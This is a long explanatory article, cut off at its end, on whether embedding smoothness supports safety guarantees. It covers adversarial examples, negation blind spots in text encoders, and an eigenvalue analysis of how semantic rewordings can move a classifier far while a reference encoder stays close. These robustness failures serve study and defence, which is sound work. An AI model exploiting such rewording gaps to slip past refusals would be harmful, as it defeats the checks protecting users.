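# Is the semantic smoothness of embeddings a safety property or an attack surface?

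## What does it mean for embeddings to be semantically smooth?

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a token, a sentence or another input inside a machine-learning model. Language models and text encoders (models that turn text into vectors for search, sorting or filtering) compute with these vectors rather than with letters. The usual reason for calling an embedding space semantically smooth is that texts with related meanings tend to get nearby vectors, so a small change to a vector should change the meaning only slightly.

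Semantic smoothness matters for safety because nobody can test a model on every sentence. If a chatbot refuses one dangerous request, its developers would like to conclude that it also refuses the many rewordings they never tried. They can use the distance between vectors to define which rewordings are near the original. But nearness alone doesn't justify the conclusion, and calling embeddings "smooth" tends to obscure how much more evidence is needed.

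### From text to vectors

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define in *Speech and Language Processing* as words or parts of words. English words mostly stay whole, while a twelve-word German title in their textbook breaks into 27 tokens. OpenAI's open-weight models have 201,088 possible tokens, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A model stores one vector for each possible token, called the token embedding, and learns its numbers during training. The token "delete" therefore starts out as the same vector in every sentence that contains it.

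A transformer, the standard architecture for large language models, adds context by sending the token embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for each token position, drawing on the vectors at other positions, and adds it to the vector already there. The vector for a token position at a given layer is called the hidden state, and the running sum of these updates across layers is called the residual stream. In the 2025 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin use the word "bank" in a sentence about a walk along a pond. The token embedding for "bank" has to cover both the river and financial meanings, but its hidden states can draw on "pond". Among the 18 open models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), a hidden state has between 2,880 numbers (OpenAI's gpt-oss models) and 8,192 (Llama 70B, which has 80 layers).

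To compare whole sentences, engineers represent each one as a single vector, and its position in the space depends partly on how they choose to compute it. *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) describes averaging the final-layer vectors of all the tokens, or using only the final-layer vector of a special token that marks the end of the text. The end-token method is the most common for models that process text from left to right, according to *Causal2Vec* (2025), because only the last position can draw on the entire input. Its known drawback is that the result depends heavily on the last words of the text.

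The usual explanation for why similar texts end up close together is the distributional hypothesis, which linguists proposed in the 1950s. It holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with "ongchoi". A reader who has never met the word, but finds it sauteed with garlic and served over rice, can guess that it is a leafy green like spinach. Word2vec, an early and influential method, applies the idea in training by moving a word's vector towards those of words that occur nearby in real text and away from those of words drawn at random. No step of this procedure checks meaning directly; it relies on context as a proxy, which is usually a good one.

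### Measuring closeness

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is calculated by multiplying their matching entries, adding the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

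Two dimensions are enough to see both measures at work. The vectors below are invented for illustration and come from no real model.

| Sentence | Invented vector | Distance from "delete the file" | Cosine with "delete the file" |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete the file | (4, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| remove the file | (3, 4) | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| do not delete the file | (4, 4) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| the weather is fine | (−4, 3) | 8.00 | −0.28 |

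For "remove the file", the two differences are 1 and −1, so the distance is √2, or about 1.41. The products add up to 4×3 + 3×4 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling the vector for "remove the file" to (6, 8) would increase the distance to about 5.4 but leave the cosine unchanged, because cosine doesn't depend on length. The two measures agree if every vector has length one. As Boyd and Syed (2025) point out in *Embeddings*, the squared distance then equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so a high cosine means a short distance.

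Most formal work on robustness uses the norm ball, which is the set of all vectors within a fixed distance, the radius, of a given vector. A norm is a rule for measuring a vector's length, and under some norms the "ball" is a cube. In the invented plane, the ball of radius 1.5 around "delete the file" is a disc that contains the other two sentences about the file but none about the weather.

### Three claims that share a name

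Boyd and Syed describe the basic goal of an embedding as fidelity, meaning that two vectors are close if and only if the objects they represent are similar. The "if and only if" combines two claims, and safety arguments usually include a third.

*Paraphrase closeness* is the claim that texts with similar meaning get nearby vectors. *Meaning preservation* is the converse, that nearby vectors stand for texts with the same meaning. *Output stability* is the claim that a model gives the same or nearly the same output for nearby vectors. Its definition does not mention meaning.

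The file sentences show why paraphrase closeness does not imply meaning preservation. Paraphrase closeness requires "remove the file" to lie near "delete the file", and in the invented plane it does, at least compared with the weather sentence. But it does not constrain where "do not delete the file" lies, and that sentence is at distance 1 from each command, closer to both than they are to each other. An encoder with this layout would pass any test made up only of paraphrases and unrelated sentences. An encoder that gave every sentence the same vector would put all paraphrases at distance zero, but also all contradictions. Conversely, an encoder that scatters all sentences far apart preserves meaning within a small radius, because no other sentence lies that close, but it fails completely at paraphrase closeness.

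In real embeddings, a word's nearest neighbours include both synonyms and words related in other ways. In GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, Boyd and Syed list the words nearest to "lawyer" as "attorney", "counsel", "prosecutor", "judge" and "businessman". "Attorney" is a synonym, but a prosecutor may be the lawyer's opponent in court. Jurafsky and Martin compute a cosine of 0.996 between "digital" and "information", which are not interchangeable in a sentence, using only counts of how often each word occurs near "pie", "data" and "computer". Training choices also affect which words end up close together. When the method considers only two words on either side, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" are other fictional schools; with five words on either side, they are "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy", which are related to it mainly by topic. For whole sentences, negation is a continuing concern,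 and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes it as something text encoders still handle poorly.

Both claims about meaning also need a judge of when two texts mean the same thing. In the literature this judge is called the oracle, and in practice it is people, who rarely give an unqualified yes. Jurafsky and Martin cite the linguists' principle of contrast, which holds that any difference in form brings some difference in meaning. For example, "water" and "H2O" name the same substance, but only "water" belongs in a hiking guide. Likewise, "remove the file" could mean taking it out of a folder without deleting it. For safety purposes, "same meaning" has to be read as "calls for the same behaviour in this task", so two texts can have the same meaning for one application and different meanings for another.

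A model's outputs can be stable or unstable regardless of what the encoder does. A chatbot that refuses every request has perfectly stable outputs, though it is useless. Even with a flawless encoder, a model could carry out "delete the file" but refuse "remove the file".

### Two ways to be right and two ways to fail

Suppose an assistant correctly deletes a file when told to "delete the file". Someone then edits the instruction slightly. The edit may change the instruction's meaning, the assistant's output, both, or neither.

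| | Output stays the same | Output changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning stays the same** | Correct: the assistant also deletes the file on "remove the file" | Sensitivity failure: the assistant ignores "remove the file" |
| **Meaning changes** | Invariance failure: the assistant deletes the file on "do not delete the file" | Correct: the assistant keeps the file |

The distinction between sensitivity and invariance failures comes from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), which drew it for image classifiers. Most people who worry about jailbreaks have sensitivity failures in mind, where the model refuses a request in one wording and answers it in another. Invariance failures get less attention, though they can do as much harm. For example, an assistant might give the same reassuring reply about taking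 painkillers with a glass of wine as with a glass of water, when the wine should change its answer.

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) shows both failures in BERT, an older text encoder, when trained to spot duplicate questions. The model classified "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" as a duplicate of another question about the main difference between the two, with 92.2% confidence. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" changed the answer to non-duplicate, with 92.3% confidence (a "fickle" failure). Replacing "difference" with "sameness" reversed the question, but the model still answered duplicate, and its confidence rose to 97.6% (an "obstinate" failure).

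The rows of the table can be hard to tell apart in practice. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a speaker says the weather is great and then proposes going out to have fun. Replacing "great" with "bad" changes what the sentence says about the weather but not the proposal to go out. If the model's task is to decide whether the speaker wants outdoor activities, it should give the same answer for both versions.

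### The doubt of 2013

Before language models, people who trained neural networks on images commonly assumed that outputs were stable, so that a network which classified a picture correctly would do the same for every picture in a small neighbourhood around it. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to see could make a deep image classifier mislabel an image it had got right. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Biggio and colleagues, working in computer security, had independently reached a similar result by framing the evasion of a classifier as a minimization problem and solving it. Szegedy's group also offered a first explanation. They calculated an upper bound, called a Lipschitz constant, on how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, and found that these bounds were large.

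They named such inputs adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the common definition of an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made from a real one by a small, well-crafted change that causes the network to give the wrong output. Brau and colleagues note that such changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. A model's output can therefore stay the same under thousands of small random changes and still become wrong under a change in a direction that nobody sampled. For this reason, the formal definition of output stability covers every vector in the norm ball, including the worst one.

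At its broadest, an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed so that the model's answer differs from the oracle's. Tramèr and colleagues explain that researchers found this definition hard to work with, because checking it means consulting the oracle about every new input. Researchers instead start from an input the model classifies correctly and look for a point within a fixed distance where the output changes. This method needs no oracle, but only because it assumes meaning preservation, which is that every point within that distance keeps the same true label. The assumption is fairly safe for pixels and a tiny radius, since people can't see the change. It is less safe for sentence vectors, where it depends on the encoder and has to be tested. An encoder laid out like the invented plane would violate it at distance 1.

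### What a guarantee of safety has to include

A certificate is a proof that a model's output cannot change anywhere within a given radius of a sentence's vector. It shows that the model's behaviour is stable but, as Brau and colleagues note, not that it is correct. A model that is confidently wrong on the original sentence gives the same wrong output throughout that radius. Even if the model is right on the original sentence, the same output is right for other sentences within the radius only if they call for the same behaviour.

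Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, describe a possible failure in a system that has to recognise when a user asks whether it is human. One such question is "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Asked to rephrase it, the language model Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the system's identity. If the encoder placed both inside a verified region, the proof would guarantee that the system misclassifies the rephrasing.

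A safety guarantee therefore needs output stability and meaning preservation over the same radius. If the output stays stable beyond the radius where meaning is preserved, invariance failures can occur in the outer part of the ball. If the output stops being stable before that radius, sensitivity failures can occur between the two limits. Paraphrase closeness determines how many of the rewordings that people actually use fall inside the ball.

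In the invented plane, no ball centered on "delete the file" can include the paraphrase "remove the file" and exclude the negation "do not delete the file", because the negation is closer to the center. A ball of radius 0.9 excludes both, so the guarantee covers no paraphrase. A ball of radius 1.5 includes both.

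## Do nearby sentence vectors mean the same thing?

Real encoders can have the same flaw as the invented plane, where a negated sentence lies closer to the original than a harmless rewording does. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SONAR, an encoder that represents each sentence by 1,024 numbers. The original sentence says that additional funding for a grants program "may be available". Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gives a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gives 0.98.

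One example proves little, and this comparison is imperfect. The harmless edit adds two words while the negation adds one, and "very well" also changes the meaning slightly by making the funding sound likelier. Both edits leave most of the sentence's 44 words unchanged. But larger tests have found the same pattern, and the way developers train encoders partly explains it.

### How encoders learn what belongs together

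Developers commonly train sentence encoders with contrastive examples. Each example has an anchor sentence, a positive that should end up close to it, and one or more negatives that should end up farther away. In the loss function that *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* uses, s⁺ is the cosine between the anchor and the positive, and s⁻ is the cosine between the anchor and a negative:

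loss = −log [ e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + Σ e^(s⁻)) ]

The sum runs over all the negatives. Training changes the encoder to reduce the loss, which pulls the positive towards the anchor and pushes the negatives away.

The invented plane shows why the choice of negatives matters. If the anchor is "delete the file", the positive is "remove the file" (cosine 0.96) and the only negative is "the weather is fine" (cosine −0.28), the loss is about 0.25. The position of "do not delete the file" doesn't affect this loss, because that sentence isn't in the example. If it were the negative instead (cosine 0.99), the loss would be about 0.71, and training would push it away from the anchor much harder than it pushes the weather sentence.

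The standard version of this method takes its negatives from other, randomly chosen training examples, so they are nearly always on a different topic. An encoder can then pick out the right positive by topic alone, and it gains little from recording whether a sentence contains "not". Antonyms pose a similar problem because words like "hot" and "cold" occur in much the same contexts, so a method that derives meaning from context tends to put them close together.

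The usual similarity benchmarks do little to correct this. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes the scale on which people rate sentence pairs for these benchmarks, which runs from 0 for different topics, through 0.2 for a shared topic only, to 1 for complete equivalence. The scale has no separate place for contradiction, so it is unclear where a rater should put "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", which share a topic and nearly all their details.

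### Negated sentences stay close

Cao tested ten encoders, all from 2024 or earlier, on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Cao used a software tool to negate the first sentence of each pair, then compared the cosine between the two original sentences with the cosine between the first sentence and its negation.

Cosines in the general-purpose encoders rose with human similarity ratings, so they tracked paraphrase closeness fairly well. Their absolute values were less informative. Pairs that people rated between 0 and 0.2 mostly got cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, and in one family of encoders between 0.6 and 1. A cosine of 0.7 can therefore indicate a close match in one encoder and an unrelated pair in another.

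The results for meaning preservation were much worse. Among the pairs that people had rated least similar, the first sentence was closer to its negation than to its partner in 99% of cases. That isn't alarming on its own, because a sentence has more in common with its negation than with a remark about something else. It is more worrying that the negation was also closer in about 23% of the pairs rated between 0.8 and 1, which are close to being paraphrases, as it is in the invented plane. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the figure was 52%.

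One of Cao's examples compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that people rated 0.96 for similarity. Eight of nine encoders gave the negation a higher cosine than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95. No attacker chose these sentences. Engineered collisions, in which unrelated texts get nearly the same vector, are a separate problem.

Kersting and colleagues report a more favourable result for distance. They had a language model rewrite sentences from US federal regulations, either by changing the wording slightly or by contradicting or distorting the meaning. Cosine comparison with the original text ranked a distorted passage as farther away than a faithful one about 92% of the time. However, their instructions kept the faithful rewrites very close to the original wording and let the distortions depart freely from it. One distorted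 version of a rule about exchange fees includes the phrase "mysterious, almost mythical circumstances". The test shows that cosine detects large departures from a text, which is easier than detecting the addition of a "not".

### What retraining repaired and what it cost

If random negatives cause the problem, adding negated sentences to the training data should help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* tested this on MPNet, an encoder already trained on a billion sentence pairs. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 sentences. The negated versions included sentences with "not", "no" or "never", prefixes such as "un-", and antonyms. The researchers used the hedged versions, such as "I will probably go to school", as positives and the negated versions as negatives. They called the retrained encoder HedgeMPNet.

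Before retraining, "Global warming is real" had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax", but only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". After retraining, its similarity to the hoax sentence fell to 0.39, and its similarity to the sentence that agrees with it rose to 0.85. The benchmark results were more mixed.

| Test | MPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking documents for two contrasting queries (NevIR; chance is 25) | 8.1 | 40.6 |
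| Queries that exclude something (ExcluIR; chance is 50) | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| General classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| General retrieval | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| General clustering | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| Average over 56 general datasets | 58.8 | 57.1 |

MPNet's score of 8.1 on NevIR is far below chance because a model gets credit only when it ranks the documents correctly for both queries. An encoder that ignores the difference between the queries ranks the same document first each time, so it gets one query right and receives no credit. HedgeMPNet does much better but still fails on most pairs. Its general average drops only slightly, but it loses about seven points each in retrieval and clustering, the tasks that depend most on topic. More negation data improved the negation scores further but lowered general performance, and the researchers judged the best balance to be around 150,000 examples.

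Using hedged sentences as positives also trains HedgeMPNet to give a sentence a similar vector with or without "probably". That may suit a search engine, but a system that acts on instructions may need to treat the word as a reason to wait.

### Is negation missing from the vector?

An encoder could fail these tests because its vectors contain no information about negation, or because they contain it but it has little influence on the cosine. Cao favours the second explanation and proposes a fix that leaves the encoder unchanged. The method finds the entries of the vector that best separate paraphrases from negations in a training set, and gives those entries more weight in the cosine. The reweighting significantly improved negation awareness. Tasks that depend on topic can keep using the unweighted vectors.

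Encoders that place images and captions in one space show the same thing more directly. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) used CLIP, a 2021 model of this kind, to rank photographs by their similarity to "a X" and to "no X" for many kinds of object. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.94. For a "no X" query, an image without the object outscored an image with it only 11% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Variants that other researchers had retrained, mostly to handle negation, scored between 9% and 19%.

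Yet the difference between the vectors for "not X" and "X" pointed in a similar direction for different objects, with an average cosine of 0.62. When Alshehri and colleagues amplified the part of the query vector that the object's name did not account for, the success rate for negation rose from 12% to about 66%. CLIP's vectors do contain a signal for negation, but the signal for the object is much stronger. Amplification did not fix queries of the form "neither A nor B", for which the extra signal pointed the wrong way.

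Much of the difficulty with negation seems to come from reducing each text to a single vector before comparing the texts. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) compared 20 search models. Those that compute a separate vector for each text and then compare the vectors did poorly on every type of negation, except for Sentence-T5, a model trained for semantic similarity. All but one of the cross-encoders, which process both texts together, did well.

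### Directions that track meaning

If some directions in the space carry meaning better than others, a method that finds them could track meaning more reliably than plain distance does. Two studies from 2026 support this idea, though they measured the hidden states of generative language models rather than the output of sentence encoders.

In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) studied nine open models with 4 to 16 billion parameters. They built 1,400 groups of synthetic sentences, 57,400 in all, each with an anchor, 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning. For an anchor that asks about France's official language, the sentences with a different meaning range from a question about France's currency to one about the longest river in South America. They recorded the hidden state at the last token and looked for directions in which it moved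 a lot when the meaning changed but little when the sentence was paraphrased.

The displacement between the centres of two groups lay almost entirely along these directions, with only 1% to 2.3% of its squared length outside them. The researchers then replaced the part of a hidden state that lay along these directions with the same part from another sentence. They measured the effect on the model's next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.03 to 0.05 when the other sentence was a paraphrase, 0.34 to 0.43 when it had a different meaning but came from the same group, and about 0.98 when it came from another group.

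The differences are large and consistent, but they partly follow from the method. The researchers chose directions along which paraphrases barely differ, so swapping in a paraphrase's component should change little. The groups also have different subjects, so the first result mostly concerns topic. Swapping the remaining component also changed the output, which suggests that it contains some of the meaning.

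Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, used a similar synthetic dataset and seven models. They trained 256 directions, the "atoms", to reconstruct changes of meaning while responding as little as possible to paraphrase. Their main measure is the squared movement along these directions caused by a change of meaning, divided by the average squared movement caused by paraphrases of the same sentence. A ratio above 1 means that the change of meaning causes more movement. The ratio was between 1.05 and 2.05 for the learned directions, and between 1.26 and 2.19 when the method could adjust their strength to the sentence.

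Random directions scored between 0.57 and 0.86. Because they roughly sample the whole space, these scores suggest that changes of meaning typically moved the hidden state less than paraphrases did, probably because a paraphrase can rewrite the whole sentence while a change of meaning may replace one word. So paraphrases do not stay close together in absolute distance, even where the learned directions separate them from changes of meaning.

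The atoms also affect what the models do. Removing their contribution from a changed sentence moved the model's predictions 7% to 29% of the way back towards those for the original, while removing control directions had almost no effect. But the atoms are only partly reproducible, with 24% to 47% having a near-identical match across training runs from the same starting point. When Ahtesham and Zhong used the atoms to match paraphrases to their originals among 1,400 candidates, the top match was correct 29% to 46% of the time. That beat a standard method of compressing the vectors but is a modest result for paraphrase closeness.

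### When two models measure distance differently

A reworded text's vector can be close to the original's in one model and far from it in another. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) analyse a common setup where a reference encoder measures whether a rewording is close enough to count as a paraphrase, while a separate target model classifies the text. They ask how far the target's vector can move while the reference's vector stays within a distance η, the budget, of the original.

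Text changes in discrete steps, so the analysis uses a continuous approximation near the original text, where u lists small amounts of different edits. For small changes, the squared distance that the reference vector moves is uᵀBu, and for the target vector it is uᵀAu. The matrices A and B come from the derivatives of the two models' vectors with respect to u. If uᵀBu is at most η², the maximum of uᵀAu is η²λ\*, where λ\* is the largest generalised eigenvalue, meaning the largest λ that satisfies Au = λBu for some nonzero u. Under this approximation, the target vector can therefore move at most √λ\* times as far as the reference vector.

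An invented case with two edits shows how this works. Let a be the amount by which a rewording makes the sentence more formal and b the amount by which it makes it longer. Suppose the reference's squared distance is 4a² + b² and the target's is 20a² + 16ab + 5b². In matrix form, B has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while A has rows (20, 8) and (8, 5). Setting the determinant of A − λB to zero gives

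(20 − 4λ)(5 − λ) − 64 = 4(λ − 1)(λ − 9) = 0,

so λ is 1 or 9. With a budget of 0.2, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.98 in the reference encoder, the possible movements include these:

| Rewording | Distance in the reference | Distance in the target |
|---|---|---|
| More formal only | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Longer only | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| More formal and longer (a = 0.07, b = 0.14) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| More formal and shorter (a = 0.07, b = −0.14) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

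The reference encoder places all four equally close. Testing each edit separately would miss the worst case, in which the combined edits move the target's vector three times as far as the reference's.

A large movement changes the target's classification only if it crosses the decision boundary. If the original lies 0.5 from the boundary and the combined edit points straight at the boundary, the classification changes, although neither edit alone would be enough. If the combined edit runs parallel to the boundary, the classification stays the same. The index λ\* therefore gives an upper limit on the danger, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari define a second quantity that measures only movement towards the boundary.

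They tested the theory on FinBERT, a classifier of financial sentiment, with a small Sentence-BERT encoder as the reference. Across 190 sentences, the squared movement in the worst direction was typically about 110 times the movement towards the boundary, or about 30 times when they estimated it from generated paraphrases. Their boundary-based score was good at picking out fragile sentences, ranking a sentence that had a successful rewording above one that didn't about 91% of the time. But it was poor at predicting how many sentences would fail. At the largest budgets it implied that about 97% were vulnerable, while the generated paraphrases reached the boundary for about 39%. The gap comes partly from the limited number of paraphrases and partly from the linear approximation, which held only up to a budget of about 0.03, while no generated paraphrase was closer than about 0.25.

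The negation results also show why a high λ\* is hard to interpret. The theory defines a paraphrase as whatever the reference encoder places nearby, and such an encoder may place "profits did not rise" very near "profits rose", even though a sentiment classifier should give the two sentences different answers. A high λ\* can therefore mean that the target is too sensitive to harmless rewording or that the reference is not sensitive enough to a change of meaning, and telling which requires a judgment of meaning independent of both models. If an edit changes the target's output but leaves the reference's unchanged, the ratio has no upper limit.

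### Which changes of meaning does distance register?

The distance between sentence vectors most reliably reflects a change of subject. In the CLIP experiments, replacing one object in a query with another substantially reordered the images, but replacing "and" with "or" had about as little effect as a trivial rephrasing. Audio encoders show the same pattern. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that in both CLAP and WAVE-7B, a query with a negation was at least as close to the same query without the negation as to its own paraphrase. On several measures, the failure was worse in WAVE-7B.

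Quantities may be another weak point. SONAR comes with a decoder that turns vectors back into text, and Kersting and colleagues used it on a sentence that estimates a cost at $29 million, with a range of $7.7 million to $87 million. After they added slight random noise to the vector, all ten decoded sentences kept the $29 million but none kept the range. One gave it as $7,700 to $8,700. They show no decoding without noise, so the errors may come from the decoder rather than the layout of the space.

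Hidden states in generative models have a different profile. Ahtesham and Zhong broke down their ratio by type of change for four models:

| Change of meaning | Ratio to paraphrase movement |
|---|---|
| Negation | 1.69–4.82 |
| Time | 1.46–2.32 |
| Quantity | 0.91–1.76 |
| Intent | 0.84–1.57 |
| Relation | 0.81–1.35 |
| Attribute | 0.60–0.83 |
| Entity, such as dolphins to whales | 0.49–0.58 |

Sentence encoders tend to miss negation, but it registers most strongly along these learned directions. Swapping one entity for another registers only about half as strongly as a paraphrase, even though the method trained the directions to track meaning. A check that works on one kind of vector may therefore miss what a check on the other would catch. In medical or chemical questions, the name of the substance can matter as much as a "not", so developers of an assistant that handles them would have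 to test both negation and entity swaps on the vectors they use.

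## What happens inside a language model when its vectors are moved slightly?

A safety guarantee also needs stable outputs. A generative language model outputs probabilities for the next token, so researchers can test stability directly by running the model on a prompt, replacing the hidden state at one layer with a slightly different vector, and letting the remaining layers finish the computation.

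### Moving from one prompt to another

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved a hidden state in a straight line from one prompt to another. In one pair, the first prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very", for which the model's top prediction was "quiet". The second prompt ended in "in" instead of "very", and the top prediction was "a". Let A and B be the hidden states of the two prompts after the first layer, at the last token. The experiment then has four steps:

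1. Run the model on the first prompt and record the last layer's vector at the last token.
2. Run it on the first prompt again, but replace A with A + α(B − A). This vector is A when α is 0, B when α is 1, and the midpoint when α is 0.5.
3. Measure d(α), the Euclidean distance between the last-layer vectors of the two runs.
4. Repeat for 50 evenly spaced values of α and divide every distance by d(1), so that each curve starts at 0 and ends at 1.

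If the output changed in proportion to the hidden state, the curve would be a straight line. In Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, it was nearly straight for similar prompts, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". For dissimilar prompts, like the pair about the house, the curve stayed flat, jumped sharply, then flattened again. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the space contains stable regions, where small moves hardly change the output, separated by narrow boundaries where small moves change it a lot.

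They repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and steepened during training. Untrained models gave almost straight lines, so the regions are learned rather than a by-product of the architecture.

Dividing by d(1) hides the size of the total change. That change may be much smaller between "mist" and "dust" than between the prompts about the house, so the straight line from "mist" to "dust" is not a sign of instability. The regions also seem to follow the next word more closely than the meaning. In one of the "dissimilar" pairs, a woman picks up the phone "to call her" in one prompt and "to call him" in the other. A reader would find these sentences very similar, but the model continued the first with "mom" and ended the second with a full stop.

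Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, with Gemma as a notable exception. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) has since weakened that exception by reporting flat regions, or plateaus, in Gemma-2-9B and five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. However, its experiments rotated the hidden state towards chosen directions instead of moving it between two prompts.

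### How the layers flatten a small change

Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the feed-forward blocks. When they held the output of these blocks constant along the path from A to B, the plateaus disappeared. Holding the attention output constant had little effect. Each layer pulled the intermediate vectors towards one end of the path or the other, so the jump became sharper as a changed vector passed through more layers.

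Other experiments also found that later layers undo part of a change. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the residual stream and found that the cosine between the disturbed and undisturbed hidden states returned towards 1 over the following layers. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports a similar recovery after moving hidden states in the middle layers. When it moved them at the very start of the model, their paths varied widely and often ended far from the normal course.

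Plateaus seem to surround the hidden states that a model produces from real text, rather than every point in the space. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, rotated GPT-2 small's hidden states in random directions. For hidden states from real text, the next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, a large move that lowers the cosine similarity with the original to 0.77 and covers a distance equal to 68% of the vector's length. There was no plateau when they started from random vectors. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, also found no plateaus around artificial hidden states, which they assembled from directions that an interpretability tool had extracted from the model. A developer therefore can't assume that stability measured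 around hidden states from real prompts also holds around vectors that no prompt produces.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested one explanation for the plateaus. Many researchers think that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which forces the concepts' directions to overlap slightly. Each active concept then produces a faint false signal for others, and the model needs some way to suppress faint signals while preserving real ones. If the plateaus provide this suppression, a move towards a single concept should leave the plateau sooner than an equally long move towards a mixture of two.

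To find the direction for a concept such as gender, they averaged the differences between the hidden states of matched prompts like "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rescaled each direction so that a move of length 1 just leaves the plateau, and fitted the boundary for a mixture containing amounts x and y of two directions with the formula

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, the boundary is a circle, and mixtures leave the plateau at the same length as single concepts. The measured p was about 2 for random directions and had a median of 2.3 for pairs of concepts in Gemma-2-9B. At p = 2.3, an even mixture reaches the boundary at x = y = 0.74, a length of 0.74 × √2, or 1.05, so the model tolerates a move about 5% longer towards the mixture than towards a single concept. The pattern held in all six models, but the effect is small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that it would be larger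 if they knew the model's true concept directions. They acknowledge that plateaus may have another cause, such as a general tendency to pull unusual vectors back towards normal ones.

The differences between directions matter more for safety. On one measure of output change, the most responsive direction was up to 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive one. A model that leaves its plateau can also still write coherently. Given the opening "The other day I met someone who", Gemma-2-9B wrote about a man interested in moving to Austin, Texas. With its hidden state rotated 30° towards poverty, it wrote fluently about a man who couldn't afford food.

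### Vectors that match no token

Almost all the vectors in a norm ball around a token embedding belong to no token. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista et al., 2025) tested how models handle such vectors by mixing the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" in different proportions and using the mixture in place of a word in a question. When asked whether the mixture was red, Llama 3 shifted smoothly from "yes" to "no" as the share of bananas rose. It also classified every mixture as a fruit.

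The mixtures had properties that neither word has by default. When Marro and colleagues asked for the most common colour of mixtures of "apple" and "banana", Llama 3 and several other models answered "green" for some intermediate ones, instead of red or yellow. The researchers take this to mean that the models recognise a fruit between apples and bananas with a colour of its own. A simpler explanation is that both fruits can be green, so the models answer "green" when the evidence for red and yellow is divided. Under either explanation, knowing that the mixture lies between two familiar words is not enough to predict the answer.

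The gradual shift in probability from "yes" to "no" can still cause a sudden change in behaviour. If a system always outputs the most likely token, its answer flips when the two probabilities cross, however smoothly they change.

An attention block combines vectors from different positions using a weight for each one. In another experiment, Marro and colleagues multiplied the weight of a token by a number they call its duration, which is normally 1. They gave Llama 3 a sentence containing only the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentioned. As they reduced the duration of the four tokens, the answer went from 4 to 3, 2 and 1, although the tokens and their embeddings stayed the same. Over 200 counting tasks, the models produced on average 190% more distinct answers than counting tokens would have. A norm ball around the embeddings would not cover this kind of change, because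 embedding distance doesn't measure duration.

### Jumps caused by rounding

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding can erase a tiny change to a vector or push a stored number to the next value the format allows. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied these effects in Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They changed the input embedding in extremely small steps and divided the resulting change in the final hidden state by the step size.

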